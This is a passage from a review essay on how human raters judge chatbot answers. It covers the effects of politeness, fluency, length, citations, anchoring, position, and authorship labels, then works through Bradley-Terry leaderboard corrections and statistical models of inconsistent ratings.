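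Politeness, by contrast, seems to have made students less likely to accept a chatbot's errors in an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers gave 196 students a difficult 30-question quiz, and 120 of them had help from a simulated chatbot that was wrong on nine questions. One question asked who designed Hearst Castle in California. The correct reply named the architect Julia Morgan, and the false one credited an invented Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. One of the four options always matched the chatbot's false answer, so the researchers could count how often students chose it.

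The chatbot's replies to 52 of these students contained phrases such as "with respect", and its replies to the other 68 were neutral in tone. Pak and colleagues report that students chose the false answer 20% of the time with the polite chatbot and 25% of the time with the neutral one, an effect they describe as modest.

These rates can't be shares of the false answers, however. Suppose the polite group accepted 62% of the chatbot's correct answers, as the corresponding figure for correct answers would then mean, and 20% of its false ones. The chatbot was right on 70% of the questions. Even if students got every question right on which they rejected a false answer, their average score could be no higher than

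0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.674,

or about 67%. Their actual average was 69%. The figures do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions. Since the chatbot gave false answers to only 30% of the questions, dividing by 0.30 gives the share of false answers that students accepted, and dividing by 0.70 does the same for correct ones.

| Chatbot's tone | False answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Trust in the chatbot, out of 10 |
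|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 83% | about 91% | 6.0 |
| Polite | about 67% | about 89% | 5.7 |

On this reading, both the effect and the underlying problem are larger than Pak and colleagues suggest. Students in both groups accepted most of the false answers. The polite tone made them reject more false answers but hardly any more correct ones, so it did more than make them generally suspicious.

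Trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed that politeness changed how many errors people accepted.

Politeness helped, although warmth and a conversational style seem to do harm. Students with the polite chatbot reported more mental effort, and Pak and colleagues suggest that the tone made them pay more attention. They also consider that the students may have been responding to the novelty of a polite chatbot.

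Another explanation is that the polite replies may have been less conversational and less fluent than the neutral ones. To make the polite version of the Hearst Castle answers, the researchers asked a chatbot to add politeness markers and also to make the text "less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry". The replies were stiff. For example, the false answer about Fabbroni ended by saying that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry". If the polite replies did read worse, the finding fits with Liao and Sundar's, and with the idea that people look harder at text that reads badly. Deciding between these explanations would require a test with polite replies that read as well as the neutral ones.

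The students also saw whether they had answered correctly after every question, so unlike many raters, they could learn during the quiz that the chatbot made mistakes.

### Clearer writing without more credibility

None of these experiments varied linguistic fluency while holding everything else constant. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close by comparing two well-written sources. It used the openings of four Wikipedia articles, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, and entries of about the same length that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Each of 606 participants read two texts from each source and rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 adjectives, such as "accurate", "trustworthy", "clear" and "interesting". Whether the texts appeared as a ChatGPT reply, a Wikipedia page or plain text made no significant difference to the ratings.

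Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, and spent about 5% less time per word on them. They did not rate the texts significantly higher on trustworthiness or on competence, which combined accuracy, completeness and knowledge. Aktepe and Heck found a similar result with colour contrast, which made text faster to read but did not make it seem truer.

The study also shows why correlations between ratings are weak evidence about causes. Ratings of clarity and competence had a correlation of 0.64, almost as high as the one between assertiveness and quality in Hosking and colleagues' data, but the clearer texts weren't rated as more competent. The two ratings may have been correlated because some participants liked everything they read.

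Several things could still have hidden an effect. The typical competence rating was about 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The Wikipedia texts may have contained better information, which could have offset ChatGPT's clearer writing. The difference in clarity was also fairly small, since Wikipedia's prose isn't hard to read.

Huschens and colleagues checked ChatGPT's texts for major mistakes and found none, so participants had no major ones to miss. The result counts against the claim that clearer text always seems more credible, but it provides little evidence about whether good prose hides false statements.

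### When experienced readers miss errors

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied missed errors directly, but without an experimental comparison. They put 23 prompts to four chatbots over three rounds. Three members of the research team evaluated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two others evaluated the answers separately, then analysed the evaluators' scores and comments. All were academics who knew the purpose of the study. In the first two rounds they used five-point scales for qualities such as correctness, relevance and depth, and in the third they reported errors with a yes or no and a description.

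The evaluators often took length and references as signs of quality. One complained that an answer's data was "not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the analysts thought the answer clear and complete. Asked about passengers' rights when a bus is late, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat, a chatbot by the French company Mistral, wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that Gemini's longer answer did not give better information, and that its many references created an illusion of validity that the evaluators did not always criticise.

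Evaluators also rarely reported irrelevant material, and tended to treat additional details as a benefit even when nobody had asked for them. For example, LeChat was asked to plan a cherry blossom trip to Japan that could only take place in mid-May. It suggested three cherry blossom festivals outside those dates, and mentioned only at the end that most trees would have finished flowering.

The evaluators also mixed up qualities they were supposed to judge separately. In the first round, for example, some comments under correctness were about depth or bias. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had reduced a detailed set of criteria to a few general impressions, much as the crowdworkers seem to have done with the distractor answers.

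For the third round, the researchers wrote prompts about things that did not exist. One asked about changes introduced by a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers regard this list as speculative and misleading, and none of the evaluators reported it. This example is debatable because an evaluator could reasonably have thought that Gemini had corrected the false premise and then offered related information. Gemini failed more clearly when it described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, citing credible references on related topics as support.

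Oliveira and colleagues argue that the evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible, but their design can't establish this. They did not vary fluency, and the well-written answers that misled people were often also long, well organised and full of references. The prompts and the evaluation forms changed between rounds, and either could have changed what the evaluators noticed. There were also only three evaluators, so one person's habits could have shaped the whole result.

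The study shows that people can miss chatbot errors even when they have academic experience and an explicit interest in such errors. To measure how much the prose contributed, researchers would have to show evaluators the same false claims in better and worse writing, keep the length, references and expressed confidence the same, and count the errors missed in each version.

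## How length, layout, order and named authorship change a judgement

Public leaderboards offer a cheaper but weaker way to study style than showing raters the same content in different forms. They collect votes on so many pairs of answers that analysts can estimate how much greater length or a bulleted list tends to help an answer win votes, whichever model wrote it. Analysts do this by extending the method that turns votes into ratings.

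### From votes to ratings

A leaderboard can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that has mostly met weak opponents would look too good. The Bradley-Terry model gets round this by taking the opponent's strength into account. With β for a model's strength, the chess formula simplifies to

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. One unit of β equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points (often called Elo points) on the chess scale.

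*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, estimated the models' strengths. Each vote becomes a row of data with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model, plus a record of who won. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that give the lowest average penalty across all votes. The penalty for a vote is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the actual winner winning, as calculated from the strengths. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

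The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each gap is 0.405, the gap between A and C is 0.81, and A should beat C 69% of the time. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe a model's appeal. It will be wrong if, say, A and C attract voters with quite different kinds of questions.

### Adding style to the equation

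Strength in this sense means whatever wins votes. A model that habitually writes long answers with tidy headings will get a higher β if voters like long answers with tidy headings, even if its content is no better than anyone else's. In August 2024, Li and his co-authors added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·(z_A − z_B)).

Here z measures a feature of the particular answer, such as its length, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. With several features, the formula has one such term for each. Li and colleagues used four: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold phrases and lists. Markdown is the simple notation that chatbots use for formatting.

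They replaced the difference in length with that difference divided by the two answers' combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second.

Suppose two models are equally good, so β_A = β_B, but A's answers have a style advantage worth 0.4. Then A wins

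σ(0.4) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 60%

of the votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can only explain this by making A stronger, and puts it 0.4 × 174 ≈ 70 Elo points ahead. With the style term in the equation, the 0.4 goes to style and the models tie. A style advantage of just 0.04 would be enough to create a lead of seven points, the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026.

The regression can separate style from strength because each model's answers vary in style. A model that is usually wordy sometimes writes the shorter answer. If it wins less often when it does, length was probably helping it. If each model's answers never varied in length, no number of votes could separate length from strength in the formula above.

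Li and colleagues found that length was by far the most important of the four features and that markdown had much smaller effects. After they adjusted for all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

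In 2025 Arena added the number of emojis and the positivity of an answer's tone to the features it controls for, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival leaderboard. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, without style control, for its web search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

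Style control also covers only the features that someone has chosen to count. Arena's original four don't include an assertive tone, for example, and a developer who wants votes can tune a model on anything voters like. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to optimise for human preference, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena added the public version separately and changed its policies.

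### Is a longer answer a better one?

A longer answer can be a better one. For example, an answer to a reasoning problem that shows its working will be longer than one that doesn't, and is often better. Li and colleagues give this example and say that their analysis is observational and can't rule out such confounding.

Suppose voters care only about completeness, not length. Complete answers tend to be longer, so length will still predict votes and its coefficient γ will be positive. Adjusting for length will then remove part of the lead that a model earned by being thorough. The opposite error is also possible, because any feature that sways voters without improving the answer will count as quality in β if the regression leaves it out.

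A rating adjusted for length and layout is best read as an estimate of how a model would do against answers that match its own in both, which isn't quite the same as a measure of substance. Somebody choosing a chatbot for everyday use may reasonably prefer the unadjusted rating, because they will have to read the headings and extra paragraphs too. Neither rating is a good guide to which model makes fewer mistakes.

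Some evidence suggests that people overvalue length. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji built a set of deliberately flawed answers and found that raters preferred those with factual errors to those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. An answer can be too short to be useful, but that preference is hard to defend as a general policy.

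Votes on search-augmented models, which look things up on the web before answering, suggest that the preference for longer answers is partly sensible. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated a length coefficient of 0.334 across all prompts but only 0.156 for prompts that asked for a specific fact. If one answer is ahead by one unit on the study's normalised scale and the two are otherwise level, it would win about 58% of the time across all prompts and 54% on the factual ones. If voters simply liked long text, the effect should be equally strong for every kind of prompt. They seem instead to want more text when the question calls for it, although they still leaned towards the longer answer when they had asked only for a fact.

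Both are probably happening, and more votes of the same kind won't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would take an experiment that randomly shows voters a longer or shorter version of an answer, with the same facts in both. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Search-augmented models usually attach links to their claims so that readers can check them. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on such models between March and May 2025, from a site with 11,650 users in 136 countries. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209).

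The researchers then tested whether the content of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split the answers into separate claims, fetch the page cited for each claim, and classify the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. They added the number of claims in each category to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Relation of the cited page to the claim | Coefficient | Win rate with a lead of one unit, other things equal |
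|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant to it | 0.27 | 57% |
| Contradicts it | not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did. Voters probably see the links but don't open them, so they can't tell a good citation from a useless one.

Other explanations could account for some of this. The "irrelevant" category included invented connections, but also claims that went slightly beyond the source and citations to loosely related pages, which a reader might find useful. Longer answers contain more claims, and so more citations of every kind. Models that search more widely also cite more, and they may write better answers. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieved more won 63.9% of its battles, compared with 57.6% for a version that retrieved less. The sample may have contained too few contradictions to detect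 an effect, so the lack of a detected effect doesn't show that voters ignore them.

After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that responses linking to technology sites, community blogs and social media won slightly more often, and those linking to Wikipedia slightly less often. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for current events. That may be right, but the pattern also fits voters who notice a site's name but rarely check the page.

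In one comparison, the researchers entered a search-augmented version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena against the same model without search. They switched off its inline citations so that the links wouldn't sway the vote. The search version won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245.

### Numbers that pull a score towards them

A rater's verdict also depends on what they saw just before giving it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described what they called anchoring. People often make an estimate by adjusting an initial value, and they usually adjust too little, so different initial values produce different estimates.

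In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a random number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10, and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

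In magnitude estimation, raters can use any number they like instead of a fixed scale, and they often see a reference answer with a score of 100. Earlier research had found that raters agreed with one another more under this method. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, suspected that agreement rose because raters were all anchoring on 100.

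Researchers asked 77 crowdworkers to rate the readability and coherence of replies from three chatbots, all older and much weaker than current models. Some workers saw a reference reply scored 100 on both measures, and others saw no reference reply. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on the same screen.

| Task | Mean rating without a reference | Mean rating with a reference |
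|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| One question per screen | 61.3 | 69.0 |

Raters who saw the reference gave scores closer to 100. When both questions were on one screen, showing the reference also raised agreement between raters from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence, on a measure where 1 is perfect consistency. When the questions were on separate screens, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell slightly for readability.

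Santhanam and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, and they may well be right. But a free scale has no fixed units, so a rater who sees that a sensible human reply counts as 100 also learns what the numbers mean. The number on the wheel of fortune, by contrast, gave people no information about the United Nations. The higher averages could partly reflect a change of units, and the better agreement could partly reflect raters using the same ones. The researchers also note that they can't say whether the reference reply or its score had the effect, because the two always appeared together. The four groups had only 18 to 22 people each.

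Either way, scores are hard to compare across studies. If a reference raises every model's score by 14 points, the ranking within a study stays the same. But a chatbot that scores 59 in a study without a reference may be as good as one that scores 73 in a study with one.

People can form their own anchors without a researcher supplying one. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate either 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 or the same product starting from 1. Students who saw the large numbers first gave higher estimates, apparently because they worked out the first few steps and adjusted from there. Similarly, a rater might judge a whole batch of answers against the first one, or a long answer against its opening paragraph. This is a guess, since Tversky and Kahneman didn't test rating tasks, but shuffling the answers for each rater takes almost no effort.

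### Left and right

In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its one-model chats into battles between two random models, partway through the conversation. It found that votes in these battles favoured the model shown on the left. They also favoured models from the same developer as the earlier replies, possibly because those models replied in a similar way. Arena now corrects for each bias with an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for style.

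A term for position looks like this, where s is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + δ·s).

The more common remedy is to put each answer on a random side, as Miroyan and colleagues did. If two models are equally good and δ is 0.2, model A wins 55% of the time on the left and 45% on the right, which random placement averages to the correct 50%. Each vote is still biased, but the bias adds noise instead of always helping the same model.

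Randomly assigning sides doesn't completely remove the effect of position. Suppose A is better by 1.0, and so should win 73.1% of the time, and the left-side advantage δ is a large 0.5. Then A wins 81.8% of its battles on the left and 62.2% on the right, an average of 72.0%, so the gap between the models looks slightly smaller than it is. A model with few votes may also have appeared on the left more often by chance. An explicit position term corrects both problems if the bias is about the same for everyone.

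### Telling raters who wrote the text

To keep its votes blind, Arena discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity. In July 2025 it said these made up less than 4% of all votes. Experiments with authorship labels suggest that this precaution is worthwhile.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of these styles and asked 556 people whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the intended style. One group saw no authors' names, one saw the correct names, and one saw the names swapped. The two texts appeared in random left-right order.

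| Labels | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's text |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions to the human ones until the versions were labelled. Swapping the labels, with the texts unchanged, moved the result by 13.7 percentage points. The human label added about 0.28 to a version's Bradley-Terry score, or 48 Elo points. The swap had a larger effect on 13 language models given the same task, moving their choices by 34.3 percentage points.

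The labels named Queneau and his translator on one side and GPT-4 on the other, so people may have been favouring a famous author as well as a human one. Haverals and Martin got similar results with more neutral labels, but they tried those labels only on the language models.

The largest set of experiments concerns creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The penalty averaged 6.2%, enough to lower a story's rating from 5.0 to about 4.7 on a seven-point scale, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing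 the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration. The penalty seemed to arise because people found the work less authentic. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues found that disclosing AI assistance lowered quality ratings for argumentative essays as well as stories, particularly when AI had helped to generate new content.

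One recent experiment found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But the study was too small to contradict the larger one, whose 6.2% penalty would be 0.29 points on this scale. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 0.24-point bonus for the AI label to a 0.64-point penalty.

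Todasco and Cesare did find that the named author had a large effect on how long readers thought a story had taken to write, typically 148 minutes under a human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, although they may have guessed a longer time because they enjoyed it. Afterwards, 43 of the 300 people recruited couldn't correctly say who the author was supposed to be, which suggests that people may often miss such labels outside an experiment.

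A reader may legitimately enjoy a story more or less depending on who wrote it, but it is harder to justify judging medical advice this way, because the same words are equally accurate whoever wrote them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as slightly more reliable (d = 0.28) and slightly more empathic (d = 0.27) when it was labelled as written by a human rather than an AI. Advice credited to a human working with AI was rated no higher on either measure than advice credited to AI alone. The labels didn't change ratings of how easy the advice was to understand, so the AI label didn't simply lower people's opinion of the advice in every respect.

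Labels may also change how carefully people read. *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports an experiment with 1,500 people. Readers who were told at the outset that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information.

These effects are all modest compared with the effect of the text itself, at least in the one experiment that measured both on the same answers. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took answers from Ayers and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with physicians. They gave each participant one answer, written by either ChatGPT or a physician, and separately varied which of the two they named as its author. Participants imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 to 5.

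| Actual author | Named author | Quality | Trust | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.65 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.30 |
| Physician | Physician | 3.22 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about 0.9 points higher for quality than the physicians' answers. Naming a physician as the author raised quality scores by only about 0.2 points but trust scores by nearly 0.4. Participants liked ChatGPT's answers best when they thought a physician had written them.

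Exclusions may have skewed the comparison between labels. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed their checks, one of which was to name the supposed author correctly. Of these, 978 had read that the author was a physician and 476 that it was a chatbot. If the groups started out at similar sizes, the checks removed many more people from the chatbot group, perhaps because they missed the label or didn't believe it. Those who remained may have had stronger views about chatbots.

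It is also debatable whether relying on the label is a mistake. Most participants couldn't check whether the answers were medically accurate, and a person who thinks physicians are usually more reliable than chatbots has a reason to trust an answer more when a physician seems to have written it. But if a study measures how good the answers are, the label biases the ratings even when relying on it is reasonable. Ratings without labels are therefore better for comparing texts. To predict how patients will react to a service that tells them they are talking to a machine, it is better to collect ratings with accurate labels.

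Raters who don't know the author may still guess. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice no better than chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed came from an expert. The same prejudice may be at work without a label, or the clinicians may have first decided that the advice was good and then concluded that an expert wrote it.

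Poetry readers seem to use how much they like a poem to guess who wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people read ten poems without authors' names, five by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT. They rated each poem before answering whether a human or an AI had written it, and they tended to attribute the poems they liked to humans. Because the rating came first, the answer about the author can't have influenced it, but readers knew the study concerned authorship and may have been guessing as they read. A correlation between ratings and guesses is therefore poor evidence of bias against AI. The experiments that assigned labels at random are a much better guide to the size of that bias.

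## Why the same rater gives different scores

A rater's score for an answer can change even when the wording, layout, order and author's name stay the same. Someone who gives an answer 3 out of 5 on Monday may give it 4 on Thursday. Even a careful rater can do this. If the answer seemed fairly good, the rater may have found both 3 and 4 acceptable but had to choose one.

Much of the research on why people rate inconsistently comes from recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what else they will like. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) treats each rating as a random draw from a range of scores the person might have given. Mood, the situation and the design of the page can all influence the draw. On this view, a single score is one sample of the rater's opinion, so the same rater can give a different score when asked again.

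### Asking the same people again

Jasberg and Sizov had people rate the same trailers several times. Only 35% rated consistently, about half used two different scores, and 15% used three or more. Elangovan and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Jasberg and Sizov for the same overall figure, that 65% of users changed a rating. They add that people can change a rating within minutes, which leaves little time for their tastes to change.

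The 65% is the share of people who changed their score at least once, so it depends on how many times the researchers asked each person. Someone who gives their usual score 90% of the time still has about a 41% chance of giving a different score at least once in five ratings.

Scores in the middle of the scale seem to be the least stable. In two 2009 studies led by Xavier Amatriain, people repeated very high and very low ratings more consistently than those in between. Elangovan and colleagues, who cite these studies, expect noise to matter most in model evaluation when the outputs are neither very good nor very bad.

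Preferences are unstable too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Participants compared two replies to one of their own past queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called that reply "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

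A little algebra makes the 68% easier to interpret. Suppose a rater has a stable preference, and each vote matches it with probability p, independently of earlier votes. Two votes agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)².

With p = 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A rater's vote would then differ from their stable preference one time in five, so even a system that predicted everyone's stable preferences perfectly would match only about 80% of individual votes. For the slight preferences, p is about 0.71.

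This estimate is rough because it treats all the pairs as equally hard and ignores people who switched to "about the same", which the study counted as a change. The gap between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in six. The researchers still acted on it by testing their models only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

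Few researchers check whether a rater gives the same answers when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported test-retest agreement. That is very few, even allowing for the many papers that had no reason to report it. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough detail to work out how long the researchers waited before repeating the questions. Most of the others repeated them in the same session, when raters may remember their earlier answers. Two papers that compared different intervals found that raters became less consistent as the interval grew.

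Abercrombie and colleagues had crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another, and then label them again two weeks later. The 16 people who completed both rounds gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, not much more often than they agreed with one another (66.7%). Each person's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the average. But the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

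The number of possible answers also affects how often answers agree by chance. Agreement was 74.4% for offensive language, with two labels, and 72.6% for whether one sentence followed from another, with three. Random answers would agree half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three, so 72.6% is arguably the better result.

### When a changed score isn't noise

Some raters change their verdicts because they have learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept about 65% of their original labels for a given technique. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so the totals alone don't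 show this instability.

Some of the changes were consistent shifts rather than noise. Annotators used "liking" 25% less often in the second round and "labeling", a more specific technique, 46% more often. Markiewicz and colleagues think that annotators were getting better at the task, and report that language models given the later labels as examples did slightly better at detecting the techniques. However, the researchers tested those models against labels that the same annotators had produced between the two rounds, so the improvement could mean that the annotators had become more accurate, or only that they had settled into habits.

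Experts also changed their labels less than non-experts. Their self-agreement averaged 0.51, compared with 0.39 for non-experts, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

People may be more consistent about where something happens in a text than about what to call it. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels, on similar scales from chance to perfect agreement. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference.

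One person's reading of Sumerian myths is weak evidence about how people check chatbot output. But if the pattern holds more widely, a rater who checks the same text twice may mark the same sentence both times but call it a factual error the first time and a misleading omission the second. Researchers could then trust where a rater marks an error more than how the rater classifies it.

### From a hidden quality to a score

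A simple model explains how a rater with a steady opinion can give unsteady scores. Each time the rater reads an answer, they form an impression x, which is the answer's quality q plus random noise:

x = q + ε.

The noise ε follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The rater reports a score from 1 to 5, never the impression x itself. Cuts at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 separate the scores, so an impression of 3.4 becomes a 3 and one of 3.6 becomes a 4. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model.

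Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. An answer of quality 3 gets a 3 if the noise lies between −0.5 and 0.5:

P(score of 3) = Φ(0.5/0.7) − Φ(−0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.525,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The other probabilities follow in the same way. To find the chance of the same score twice, square the probability of each score and add up the squares. For quality 3, this gives 0.525² + 2 × 0.221² + 2 × 0.016² ≈ 0.37.

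| Quality | Score of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Same score twice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | 22.1% | 52.5% | 22.1% | 1.6% | 37% | 3.00 |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.1% | 52.5% | 23.8% | 38% | 3.98 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.1% | 76.2% | 63% | 4.75 |

The rater is equally uncertain about all three answers but gives the best one the same score much more often, because the scale stops at 5. When noise pushes the rater's impression of an excellent answer upwards, the score stays at 5, while a middling answer's score can move either way. The model therefore reproduces the pattern in Amatriain's studies without assuming that people are surer about excellent films than about average ones. They may also be surer, but higher agreement at the ends of the scale isn't enough to show it.

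Measuring exact agreement also makes raters look less consistent than they are. When the rater scores an answer of quality 3 twice, the two scores differ 63% of the time, but in about three-quarters of those cases they are only one point apart.

### When noise changes a ranking

Averaging many scores reduces the noise, but some always remains, and it can put two systems in the wrong order. Jasberg and Sizov give a formula for the chance of this. In terms of two language models' average scores, it is

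P(wrong order) = Φ(−d / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where d is the true gap between the averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each. If d is 0.1 and each average has noise of 0.05, the wrong model comes out ahead 8% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.02, this happens 39% of the time.

In Jasberg and Sizov's experiment, one simple recommender could rank best or worst of three depending on which round of ratings they used, even though the same people rated the same trailers each time. Jasberg and Sizov also simulated pairs of systems in which one had an average error 10% lower than the other. About 100 ratings were enough to keep the chance of a wrong ranking below 5% for very poor systems, but good ones needed at least 2,500. Noise matters more as systems improve because the gaps between them shrink while raters stay as inconsistent as before.

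Noise also limits how well a system can appear to predict people's ratings. If a rater's scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, and a prediction misses that average by Δ, the typical error is about

√(σ² + Δ²).

With σ = 0.7, a prediction that is off by half a point has a typical error of 0.86, and a perfect prediction still has a typical error of 0.70. The same limit applies to an LLM judge, a language model used in place of human raters. Even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes if its developers compare it with single human scores.

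### What the numbers on a scale mean

The cuts in the model are one point apart, but real raters may space them differently. A rater who reserves 5 for perfection makes the step from 4 to 5 much longer than the step from 3 to 4. This can change which language model has the higher average. Suppose model A always gets a 4, while model B gets a 5 half the time and a 2 the other half. Their averages are 4 and 3.5, so A leads. If a 5 is really worth 8 and the other scores keep their face value, the averages become 4 and 5, and B leads.

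Raters also use different parts of the scale. One may give mostly 2s and 3s and another mostly 4s and 5s, even when they agree about which answers are better. This does little harm if every rater scores every model. But suppose a lenient rater adds half a point to every score and a harsh one subtracts half a point. If the lenient rater scores 70% of model A's answers and 30% of model B's, and the harsh rater scores the rest, A's average rises by 0.2 points and B's falls by 0.2, so two equally good models end up 0.4 points apart.

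Rating scales also have a ceiling effect. In the threshold model, improving an answer from quality 3 to quality 4 raises its average score by 0.98 points, but improving it from 5 to 6 raises the average only from 4.75 to 4.98. A scale that separates mediocre models well may therefore hardly separate excellent ones, and adding raters does not remove the ceiling.

### Is it legitimate to average the scores?

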